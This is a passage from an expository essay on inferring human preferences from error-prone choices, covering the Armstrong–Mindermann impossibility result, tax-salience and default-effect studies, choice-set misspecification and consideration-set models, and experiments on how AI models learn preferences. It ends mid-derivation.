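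So far this shows only a near tie. To conclude that the razor would favour a wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the pair that people would call reasonable to be more complex than the rational, anti-rational and indifferent ones. They argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. One argument uses an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias, and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, so a reasonable pair contains information about the person judging as well as the person whose behaviour it explains.

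The conjecture is less certain than the proofs. Biases are complicated, but they also make behaviour complicated, so the shortest program that predicts a person might have to model their wants and biases anyway. In that case the reasonable pair could be the simplest. But it would be simpler by only a few bits, and a difference that small depends on the programming language. A language whose basic search command finds the lowest number instead of the highest could make the reversed pair simpler. So simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between pairs, even without the conjecture.

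### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs a normative assumption that favours one planner–reward pair over another, even though both produce the same behaviour. No observation of that behaviour can confirm the assumption. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. For example, almost everyone would call paying more for chocolate because of a social security number a mistake rather than an unusual taste. Bernheim's decision to trust the price that Norma gives after a reminder also rests on a normative assumption.

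Armstrong's blog post *normative assumptions regret* tries out another normative assumption, that when people express regret, they give accurate information about their reward. In the example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. This person could prefer the phone and just like making those remarks, but under the assumption they must prefer the sword. They could still be anti-rational, wanting the sword and trying but failing to lie about it. To rule that out, the observer can check whether they also try to get the sword. If their actions keep agreeing with their words, a rational planner is the simpler explanation, so Occam's razor becomes useful once the assumption is in place.

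Expressions of regret aren't always sincere. Someone who hates a present may praise it to the relative who gave it to them, so the assumption must specify when to believe what people say. *Normative assumptions* extends the approach to other kinds of statement. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that the assumption can stay short even when the reward is complicated.

### What partial knowledge of the errors can restore

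Cross and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that it is impossible to infer preferences from behaviour alone. That is right if "alone" means that the observer accepts any planner, but even modest assumptions can change the outcome. An observer might assume that Ana's tastes don't depend on the board, and that she reads a fixed number of lines from the top and orders the drink she likes best among them. Under these assumptions, she must read more than one line, because she didn't order juice from the board that starts with juice. She can't read all three, because she ordered different drinks from the two boards. Her two orders therefore show both that she reads only two lines and that she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice. Choices between pairs of options usually lack this kind of variation, which makes attention harder to separate from value.

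Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a more general result of this kind. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who is not having one, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is $q$, treatment has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$ and no treatment has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. The doctor should therefore treat when

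$$c(1-q) \le (1-c)q, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q \ge c.$$

A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment has a $c$ of 0.1 and treats anyone whose risk is at least 10%. An observer who knows the patients' risks can find $c$ by looking for the lowest risk at which the doctor treats. If every patient's risk were either 0% or 100%, all doctors would make the same decisions and the observer would learn nothing about $c$. Uncertain cases reveal more because doctors with different priorities make different decisions about them.

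Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions the observer needs. To find $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 369 decisions determine $c$ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 3,700.

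The result extends to doctors who overlook some of the evidence. Suppose a heart tracing puts a patient's risk at 60%, but the doctor looks only at blood pressure and pulse, which suggest 5%, and sends the patient home. An observer who uses the 60% figure will infer that $c$ is above 0.6, as if the doctor minded needless treatment more than a missed heart attack. An observer who knows what the doctor looked at will use the 5% figure and infer only that $c$ is above 0.05. With enough such decisions, the second observer can find $c$ as precisely as for a doctor who uses all the evidence.

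An observer who doesn't know which evidence the doctor used can often infer that too, but needs more data. Halving the permitted error in $c$ can then require about four times as many decisions, instead of twice as many when the evidence is known. The proof also assumes, roughly, that no rule based on the wrong evidence matches the doctor's decisions almost perfectly at the doctor's own value of $c$ while differing sharply at other values.

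Laidlaw and Russell make other substantial assumptions. Each decision has two options and is independent of the others, and the right decision is always better than the wrong one. The doctor and the observer both know how the evidence relates to the true condition. The doctor may not consider all the evidence, but minimises expected loss given what they do consider. The model therefore covers inattention but not false beliefs. If a doctor with a $c$ of 0.2 believes that every risk is twice what it really is, they will start treating at a true risk of 10%, and the observer will wrongly infer that $c$ is 0.1.

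Knowing that a person's errors are small is not enough to identify their preferences. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data may not determine $c$. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying different types of film. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which type is best but not how much the viewer values the others. A viewer who settles on thrillers may give no further evidence about comedies and horror. If the observer assumes instead that the viewer's choices approach the Boltzmann formula, the less popular types keep appearing, and the observer can use their shares to infer the gaps in value. With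 $\beta = 1$, long-run shares of about 67%, 24% and 9% imply a gap of about 1 between each type and the next most popular.

Even with a detailed model of how people make mistakes, their choices can be consistent with a range of preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses rational inattention, a model in which a person gathers information only to the extent that it is worth its cost. The person's choices in several environments give inequalities that their utility and information costs must satisfy, but many combinations of utility and costs may satisfy them.

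The problem remains even when the goal is known, because beliefs can also be ambiguous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that aims for the best average outcome and correctly predicts how two treatments affect its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of cause and effect fit all the existing data but favour different treatments for the new patients. The data show only that the advantage the AI expects from one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

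### Information that can break the tie

Observers can add several kinds of information to a record of choices. Each helps only under a further assumption.

| Added information | How it could help with Ana | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors | Tests with other lists show that she reads only two lines | She makes the same error at the café |
| Changed frames | The café lists the drinks in a different order | The order affects what she notices but not what she likes |
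| Better-informed choosers | Ana orders again after someone reads her the whole board, or the observer looks at customers who always read it | The information changes only her understanding, or the other customers share her tastes |
| Measures of the decision process | A camera records that she never looked at the third line | She did not consider a drink she did not look at |

One way to measure errors is to study choices where the goal is clear. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game. Researchers can therefore infer from where players serve what they believe about their chances, including where those beliefs are wrong. Researchers have also tried to learn people's errors and rewards together from data, but they still need a starting assumption, such as that people are roughly rational. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust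 found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate measures of the decision process. Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. Her reward in one case is the exact negative of her reward in the other, and she is rational in both.

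If Alice were a computer program with accurately named variables, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But the human brain has no labelled variables. Watching Alice's eyes would help less than reading such code, because someone who glances at Bob before calling might be judging his confidence or admiring him.

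## Gathering choices made with better information

Economists often look for conditions in which people make the same kind of choice with less error, then measure the error by comparing those choices with the ones people usually make. Reading Ana the whole drinks board before she orders is a small example of this approach.

The informed choice is then the standard, provided the information doesn't also change what people want and no other serious error remains.

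### Giving people the missing information

In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tried to remove shoppers' inattention to sales tax in a Californian supermarket whose shelf labels left out the 7.375% tax added at the till. For three weeks in 2006, they put a second label showing the price, the tax and the total under the original for about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. To check that such labels worked, they showed students photographs of the shelves and asked them to write down what two products would cost at the till. The share who came within 25 cents of the right total was 18% with the ordinary labels and 75% with the new ones.

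Weekly sales fell by 2.2 items per product category, from a base of 29, compared with other toiletries in the same store and with two similar stores. That is a fall of 7.6%. To work out how much of the tax shoppers had been ignoring, the researchers needed to know what would happen if everyone noticed it. Ordinary price changes suggested that a 1% price rise reduced sales by 1.59%, so a fully noticed tax should reduce them by 1.59 × 7.375, or about 11.7%. The labels accounted for 7.6 points of this, and shoppers must already have been responding to the rest:

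$$\theta = 1 - \frac{7.6}{1.59 \times 7.375} \approx 0.35.$$

A $\theta$ of 0.35 means that a 10% sales tax reduces purchases only as much as a 3.5% price rise. Every shopper may take about a third of the tax into account, or a third of shoppers may take all of it into account and the others none. The figure is also uncertain. Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,725 placebo combinations of store, period and products, and 7% showed a fall in quantity at least as large as the real one.

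When the researchers questioned 91 shoppers at the entrance, 75% gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical shopper knew for seven out of eight products whether the tax applied. Sales also recovered once the labels came down. Both findings suggest that shoppers knew about the tax but did not think of it at the shelf.

Chetty and colleagues use the labelled purchases as a standard by assuming that shoppers choose well once they see the full price, and that the tax and its labelling matter to them only through what they buy. Because the 750 new labels might themselves have deterred people from shopping in that aisle, the researchers also looked at American beer consumption from 1970 to 2003. Shelf prices for beer include excise tax, but shops add sales tax at the till. A 1% price rise caused by excise tax reduced consumption by 0.84% on average across their estimates.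 The same rise caused by sales tax reduced it by 0.03%, or 0.05% after an adjustment because sales tax also raises the prices of other goods. The adjusted figure implies a $\theta$ of about 0.06.

The beer comparison involves no new labels. It also weakens Bernheim's objection that a posted tax might make shoppers dwell on giving money to the government, because a drinker facing a higher excise sees only a higher price. But the two estimates of attention, 0.06 and 0.35, are far apart, so an analyst can't measure attention in one market and apply the result to another. Ignoring inattention would be worse, because anyone who inferred preferences from the sales-tax changes alone would conclude that beer drinkers hardly care what they pay.

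Total sales can still hide individual mistakes. Suppose Ben buys an energy-saving light bulb because he overestimates how much it will save him, and Cara buys an ordinary one because she underestimates how much the energy-saving bulb would save her. When they are given the facts, each chooses the other kind of bulb. The energy-saving bulb has half the market before and after, so an analyst who looks only at market share will conclude that neither made a mistake.

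*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) avoided this problem by observing the same people's choices before and after they received information. A broadly representative sample of 1,533 Americans chose between compact fluorescent and incandescent bulbs at a range of prices, with real money at stake. A randomly selected group then learned how long each bulb lasts and what it costs to run, and everyone chose again. The information was meant to correct false beliefs about running costs and inattention to them. Fluorescent bulbs last about eight times as long as incandescent ones, use a quarter of the electricity and save around $40 over their lifetime.

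At baseline, people would pay $2.90 more on average for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescent one. The information raised this premium by $2.30 and the fluorescent bulb's market share by about 12 percentage points at ordinary prices. Allcott and Taubinsky also calculated the error from changes in market share, much as Chetty and colleagues did. At market prices, this method gave only about half the average error they measured directly among people close to switching.

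An error of $2.30 is still small compared with what the bulb saves. Allcott and Taubinsky had calculated that the average error would be around $7 if 20% of buyers ignored energy costs altogether. By the same arithmetic, $2.30 corresponds to about 6% of buyers ignoring them. Many participants were still willing to pay substantially more for incandescent bulbs after learning the facts, so it would be wrong to attribute all such purchases to ignorance. Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that the errors they measured could justify a subsidy of about $3 but not, on their own, a ban on incandescent bulbs.

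These conclusions assume that the intervention was what Allcott and Taubinsky call a pure nudge, which fully informs people, draws their full attention to the facts and has no other effect. They consider this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. The experiment overstates the original error if participants chose fluorescent bulbs partly to please the researchers, and understates it if they still gave too little weight to savings that arrive in many small amounts.

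A second experiment, with shoppers at a home improvement retailer, found no statistically significant effect of information on market share. Allcott and Taubinsky put the largest plausible effect at about 5 percentage points. The shops may already have displayed enough information, leaving less error to correct. Or shoppers in a busy aisle may have taken in less of what they were told, so even the "informed" group would not have been well informed.

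### Learning from people who already know

Some knowledge takes years to acquire, so researchers can't supply it just before a choice, but they can look at what experts buy for themselves. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) compared a hundred Bayer aspirin tablets at $6.29 with a hundred of a pharmacy chain's own brand at $1.99, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. People might buy Bayer because they value a familiar brand or because they wrongly think it works better, and the purchase alone doesn't show which.

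The researchers matched American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey about their jobs and knowledge. Pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. Taken at face value, the 17-point gap implies that about two thirds of the average shopper's brand-name purchases come from misjudging the brand.

That calculation assumes that pharmacists and other shoppers would get the same benefit from a brand. But pharmacists may have different tastes as well as more information. They may be thriftier, or care less about packaging. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared shoppers of similar income and background who used the same retail chain, in the same area and the same quarter of the year. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand. Occupation also made a sizeable difference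 among people who no longer worked, so free samples and staff discounts do not explain the pattern.

A more direct test compares pharmacists with other people who know as much. Among shoppers who could name the active ingredient in every remedy and believed that store brands were just as safe, occupation and a college education made little difference to what they bought. If pharmacists had unusual tastes, their purchases should still have differed from those of the other informed shoppers.

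The effect of knowledge also mostly stays within its own field. People who know the ingredients of headache remedies are no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, which suggests they aren't just thrifty. Chefs buy the store brand of these staples 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But chefs also buy more store-brand headache remedies, which their knowledge of food doesn't explain as easily. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over to other products, but a difference in taste could produce the same result.

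This method doesn't always reveal mistakes. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. People who pay extra for these brands may therefore be paying mostly for something they really like, or at least something that chefs like too.

Even for painkillers, the pharmacist's choice can be the wrong standard for someone else. If believing in Bayer makes it relieve headaches better, a shopper who learns the facts may lose some of that relief. Pharmacists also know which facts matter and how to weigh them, so the gap between their purchases and other people's combines several kinds of error. It doesn't show how much comes from never having learned about active ingredients, forgetting about them, or not thinking about them in the shop.

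### Comparing two frames when neither is better

Sometimes people choose differently under two conditions, and there is no reason to think they choose well under either. Defaults are a common example. Suppose an app asks customers for permission to use their data, and 40% give it when they have to opt in, but 80% do when they have to opt out. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what an analyst can learn from these two numbers, even if each customer sees only one version.

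If a default only ever pulls people towards itself, then the 40% who give permission when they have to opt in would also give it if it were the default, and the 20% who refuse when permission is the default would also refuse if they had to opt in. These 60% of customers choose consistently, and two thirds of them prefer to give permission. The remaining 40% go along with whatever the default is, so their choices don't reveal their preferences. The share of all customers who want to give permission is therefore between 40% (if none of this group do) and 80% (if all of them do).

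In general, let $y_0$ be the share who take an option when it is not the default, and $y_1$ the share who take it when it is. Then

$$\text{share who choose consistently} = y_0 + (1 - y_1),$$

$$\text{share of these who prefer the option} = \frac{y_0}{y_0 + (1 - y_1)}.$$

The calculation rests on four assumptions.

| Assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The frame doesn't affect what the options are worth | The "frame" is the season, and the choice is between ice cream and hot chocolate |
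| The frame people get is unrelated to how they would choose | New customers have to opt in, while long-standing customers have to opt out |
| People who choose the same option under both frames prefer it | Some customers refuse under both because they wrongly believe the app sells their data |
| The frame pulls everyone in the same direction | Some customers distrust the app and reject whatever it has preselected |

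The third assumption matters most for false beliefs and forgetting. Changing a frame can expose only the errors that depend on that frame. If an error affects people equally under both defaults, their choices stay consistent, and the method treats those choices as their preferences.

The fourth can make a large difference too. Suppose 20% of the app's customers always reject the default, 20% always give permission and 60% always accept the default. Then 40% give permission when they have to opt in and 80% when they have to opt out, as before. But only the 20% who always give permission are certain to prefer it, and the true share could be anything from 20% to 100%.

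Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. The share who joined rose from 49.1% before the change to 85.9% after it. If the four assumptions hold, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of these preferred to join. The share of all employees who preferred to join is then between 49.1% and 85.9%. If some employees choose against whichever option is the default, we can conclude only that this share is at least 35%. And if some would stay out under either system because they were impatient to spend their pay, the method would count staying out as their preference even if it was an error.

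To get a single estimate of the share of employees who wanted to join, Goldin and Reck had to estimate what those who followed the default wanted. This raises the same problem as with the pharmacists, because people who resist a default may have different tastes from people who follow it. In the pension data, groups in which more employees were consistent also had a larger share who preferred to join. If employees who followed the default had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, 70.9% of them wanted to join. If they followed it because the decision mattered little to them, the estimate falls to 56.1%. The corresponding estimates for all employees are 75.0% and 69.2%.

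An experiment could replace some of this guesswork by making the default easier to resist. Suppose the app simplifies its privacy form, and now 45% give permission when they have to opt in and 70% when they have to opt out. Consistent customers have risen from 60% to 75% of the total, and those who consistently give permission from 40% to 45%. Only a third of the 15% who became consistent want to give permission, compared with two thirds of those who were already consistent, so it would have been wrong to assume that both groups had the same tastes. This calculation assumes that the simpler form affects how easily people can act on their preferences but not the preferences themselves, and that it makes nobody less consistent.

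### Using clearer choices to guide AI systems

Developers could apply Goldin and Reck's calculation to raters who compare two chatbot answers by showing the answers in random order and treating the order as the frame. This would separate raters who favour whichever answer comes first from those who prefer the same answer in either position. It would not catch raters who miss the same false statement in either order. Developers can catch some of those raters by including test questions with known answers, but they can't check a person's own tastes this way because tastes have no known correct answer.

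Milli looks for a substitute in recommender systems, which choose what to show people on social media. These systems usually aim for engagement, such as clicks, likes, shares and replies. A click on a headline partly reflects what the user expects to find, and a reply may express irritation. Milli's method relies on one rare but strong signal, such as a user pressing "don't show me this". The method assumes this signal is good evidence of whether the user values a post, and uses it to learn what the more common behaviours indicate.

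Suppose users reply to 2% of all posts, but to 6% of the posts they reject with the button. If the rejected posts are typical of all the posts that users don't want, a post that draws a reply is three times as likely as the average post to be unwanted. A system that counted replies as successes would have learned the opposite. But if only very angry users press the button, and angry users also reply more, the rejected posts aren't typical, and the calculation will exaggerate how often a reply means that a post is unwanted. If a user doesn't press the button, that is only weak evidence that they wanted the post, because users let most unwanted posts go by without pressing it.

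Milli applied the method to millions of Twitter users, which shows that it works at scale. The evidence that the method measures what users value is weaker because it comes from a qualitative evaluation.

People can also tell an AI system what they want, but they often leave things out. In an example from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Ellis and Huang tested whether people communicate their preferences better through instructions or through choices. They had 267 adults in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write a prompt describing how they like to choose, and then choose from 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, tried to predict the new choices from either the earlier choices or the prompt.

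| What the model received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the person's own prompt, as long as they didn't come from the easiest questions. Prompts that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices, which suggests that words can convey people's preferences but people find it hard to describe them. Choices worked better for 46% of people and prompts for 28%, with the rest tied. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When they had to let the AI choose for them, 56% picked the more accurate option, excluding ties, which is not reliably better than chance. The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

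The experiment is good evidence that choices help an AI predict what people will do. It is weaker evidence about what they want, because the researchers scored both methods against people's later choices. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, the choice-based system predicts their later choice correctly. The prompt-based system predicts it incorrectly if their prompt describes what they would choose without the mistake.

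Using choices helped most for people whose choices showed reversals that standard expected-utility theory doesn't allow. For example, some participants took a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but took a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller one. The theory rules this out because the second pair divides both of the original chances by four. Among people who showed no reversals of this general kind, choices had no significant advantage over prompts. Each reversal reduced the accuracy of prompts by about 4.1 points and that of choices by about 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals may have more complicated preferences that are harder to put into words. These people may also be making errors that the AI has learned to copy, and the match rates can't distinguish the two explanations. The experiment showed participants the average payment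 and variability of every lottery, which should have removed some calculation errors.

A developer might give an AI both a person's past choices and their prompt, but the two sometimes conflict. When they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Switching models can therefore change whether the AI follows a person's words or their past choices, even if nobody has worked out which better reflects what that person wants.

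## Working out which options the person considered

A shop sells a plain pack of peanuts and a more expensive, flashy pack with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to explain choice-set misspecification, a wrong assumption about the options someone was choosing from. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

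To see how large the error can be, suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either she values the cheap pack at 2 and the flashy pack at 1, or the reverse. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, but only from the packs she notices. The robot watches her buy the flashy pack three times.

| What the robot assumes | Chance of each purchase if she prefers flashy | Chance of each purchase if she prefers cheap | Robot's belief that she prefers flashy |
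|---|---|---|---|
| She saw both packs | 73% | 27% | 95% |
| She saw only the flashy pack | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| She always notices the flashy pack, and the cheap one 30% of the time | 92% | 78% | 62% |

In the last row, a shopper who prefers the flashy pack buys it on the 70% of trips when she sees nothing else, and on 73% of the rest, which makes 92%. The robot's belief after three purchases is

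$$\frac{0.919^3}{0.919^3 + 0.781^3} \approx 0.62.$$

Allowing for inattention also changes which purchases are informative. If she buys the cheap pack, she must have noticed it that day, so one such purchase is stronger evidence than six purchases of the flashy pack. Suppose she buys the flashy pack eight times and the cheap pack twice. A robot that assumes she always saw both packs will be more than 99% sure that she prefers the flashy one. A robot that uses the 30% figure will put the chance that she prefers the cheap one at 67%.

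### How a wrong list of options distorts the inference

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors in two ways. The first is whether the robot's list has too few options, too many, or some missing and some extra. The second is whether the person considered the best option, meaning the one they would value most out of everything on either list. This gives five kinds of error rather than six, because a person can't have missed the best option if they considered everything on the robot's list and more. Freedman and colleagues set aside cases in which the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, since the robot can then tell that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe course of action.

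The five kinds were tested in simulations where a robot had to cross a 20-by-20 grid that contained lava. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. A simulated person demonstrated the best route out of those they considered. The robot inferred from that route how the person felt about lava and about time spent on the grid, then planned its own route. The table gives the robot's average regret over 24 runs, which is the number of points it lost compared with a robot that was told what the person had considered.

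| The robot's list | Did the person consider the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the wrong list usually didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its route. But regret could be large when the person had missed the best option and the robot's list both left out options the person had considered and included ones they hadn't. One such run lost 24.7 points and accounts for about half of the average in the last row.

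A wrong list can even help, which is why some of the averages are negative. If the shopper does prefer flashy packaging, the robot that wrongly assumes she saw both packs becomes 95% confident that she prefers it, which is correct, while a robot that knows what she saw stays at 50%.

Freedman and colleagues prove that gains and losses of this kind can cancel exactly. This happens when the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and is equally likely to consider the first while the robot assumes the second or to consider the second while the robot assumes the first. Swapping the lists then turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. Inattention is unlikely to meet these conditions, because a robot that works from a shop's full catalogue will nearly always assume too many options, and shoppers often overlook something they would have chosen.

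In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose someone considers two bad routes and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of options contains this route but not the other bad one, and every other route on the list is shorter and has less lava. The person then seems to have picked the worst route deliberately, so the robot infers that they want to spend a long time walking through lava.

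Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list to make this less likely. If the list includes everything the person considered, and the person considered at least two options of different value, their choice can't be the worst on the list. A longer list does not help with the peanuts, because the shopper considered only one pack. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because people take "goal" to mean the end of the route. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The robot treated this route as one the person had rejected, which lowered its score by 0.67 points.

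This was the only test that used a realistic human bias. In the others, Freedman and colleagues drew the lists at random, so the results don't show how often real inattention would cause a serious failure. A robot needs evidence about what people notice to determine how often that would happen or to correct for the inattention.

### Removing an option

Economists have developed ways to infer a person's consideration set, the options they actually considered, from their choices alone. These methods have to assume something about how the person pays attention, because otherwise the person might have noticed only the thing they bought, and the purchase would reveal no preference.

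One modest assumption is that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, call attention that works this way an attention filter. If $\Gamma(S)$ is the set of options someone notices when $S$ is available, then

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus \{x\}) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S).$$

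This holds for someone who is unaware of $x$, someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers, and someone who knows everything on sale and works out which options are worth examining.

The assumption lets researchers learn from choice reversals. Suppose a shop sells plain peanuts, flashy peanuts and cashews, and a shopper buys the flashy peanuts. When the plain ones sell out, she buys cashews instead. If she had not noticed the plain peanuts, their absence would not have changed what she noticed, so it could not have changed what she bought. She must therefore have noticed them and preferred the flashy ones. Her choices don't show how she ranks cashews. She may prefer them but have overlooked them the first time, or prefer flashy peanuts but have overlooked those the second time.

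In general, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ if they choose $x$ from some menu and choose something else when $y$ is removed. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these comparisons, and any that follow from them (if $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, then $x$ beats $z$), are all we can infer from choices under this assumption. The assumption is testable because it fails if the comparisons form a cycle.

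They use a supermarket example to argue against ranking options by Bernheim and Rangel's $P^*$. Suppose a shopper's true ranking, from best to worst, is granola, muesli, porridge, cornflakes. She visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts cornflakes and porridge there whenever it has them. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and granola goes in the first aisle only if there is space left.

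| Products on sale | In the first aisle | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Cornflakes, porridge | Porridge |
| Porridge, muesli, granola | Porridge, muesli | Muesli |
| Muesli, granola | Muesli, granola | Granola |

She never buys muesli when cornflakes are available, because the muesli is always in the other aisle, so $P^*$ ranks cornflakes above muesli. The reversals in her choices correctly give the opposite ranking. She stopped choosing porridge when cornflakes were removed, so she prefers porridge to cornflakes. She stopped choosing muesli when porridge was removed, so she prefers muesli to porridge, and therefore to cornflakes.

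The example is less damaging if the analyst knows about the aisles and discards the choices the shopper made without seeing the muesli, which leaves no grounds for ranking cornflakes above it. An analyst with only sales records wouldn't know which choices to discard, though the reversals would still be informative.

The method's main weakness is that it reveals nothing about people whose choices are consistent. Someone who never reverses a choice may have considered everything and chosen the best, or may have noticed only what they bought. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding eye-tracking data, or assuming that people always consider at least two options, so that a choice from any pair reveals a preference. The method also depends on the attention filter describing people's attention fairly well. If removing an unnoticed product clears space on a crowded shelf, the shopper may spot something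 new, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that she had considered the removed product and rejected it.

### Choice frequencies

People also make different choices from the same menu on different days, and this variation can reveal more than a single choice from each menu. In the model that Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, propose, a person notices each option $a$ with a fixed probability $\gamma(a)$, independently of the others, then takes the best of those they notice. If they notice nothing, they leave without buying. They therefore choose $a$ from the menu $A$ only if they notice it and miss everything better:

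$$p(a, A) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in A,\ b \text{ better than } a} \bigl(1 - \gamma(b)\bigr).$$

Suppose the peanut shopper notices the cheap pack 30% of the time and the flashy pack 90% of the time.

| Packs on sale | Purchases if she prefers cheap | Purchases if she prefers flashy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Cheap 30%, flashy 63% | Cheap 3%, flashy 90% |
| Cheap only | Cheap 30% | Cheap 30% |
| Flashy only | Flashy 90% | Flashy 90% |

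She buys the flashy pack more often in both cases, so purchase shares alone are a poor guide to which one she prefers. The analyst should instead check how her purchases change when one pack is missing. If she prefers the cheap pack, removing the flashy one doesn't change how often she buys the cheap one, but removing the cheap one raises purchases of the flashy one from 63% to 90%. If she prefers the flashy pack, removing it raises purchases of the cheap one, but removing the cheap one doesn't change how often she buys the flashy one. In this model, removing an option affects only how often she buys the options she likes less.

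The analyst can read the attention probabilities directly from the last two rows. Even if the shop never sells one product alone, the analyst can work them out from how often the shopper buys nothing when only two products are available. Add cashews, which she notices half the time. She leaves empty-handed on 7% of trips when the shop has cheap and flashy peanuts, 35% when it has cheap peanuts and cashews, and 5% when it has flashy peanuts and cashews. The probability that she notices the cheap pack is then

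$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.35}{0.05}} = 0.3.$$

The robot needed this figure to interpret her purchases. But estimating it requires many choices from each of several menus, made while her tastes and attention stay the same. The model also assumes that inattention is her only source of random error. If she sometimes takes the worse of two packs she has noticed, removing either pack will increase purchases of the other, and the simple test no longer works.

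An even more important assumption is that attention to a product doesn't depend on what else is on sale. Manzini and Mariotti prove that, if attention can vary freely from menu to menu, the model can fit practically any data with any preference ranking. They cite marketing research that supports the assumption, at least approximately, for brands. The option of buying nothing also matters, because if the shopper keeps looking until she notices something, her choices from a pair of products may be compatible with either preference.

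Even perfect purchase data can't separate inattention from changing moods. The shopper may notice the cheap pack 30% of the time, or she may always notice it but want it only 30% of the time. Both explanations predict the same purchases. But if she bought the flashy pack and an assistant brings her the cheap one instead, she will be pleased if she had overlooked it and annoyed if she wasn't in the mood for it.

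### Uneven responses to price and quality

Shops rarely remove products for research, but they often change prices. In *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use price changes to infer attention. Suppose everyone considers two insurance plans, A and B. If A's premium rises by a dollar, the customers who switch to B are those who had preferred A by less than a dollar. If B's premium rises instead, those who switch to A had preferred B by less than a dollar. Both groups were almost indifferent between the plans, so for small price changes they are about the same size.

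Inattention can break this symmetry. Suppose that people renew their current plan without looking at any other unless it becomes bad enough to make them search. A rise in the current plan's premium makes some people start looking, but a cut in a rival's premium goes unnoticed by anyone who isn't looking already. Let $\mu$ be the share of people who look, $s_0$ and $p_0$ the share and price of the current plan, and $s_j$ and $p_j$ those of a rival. Then

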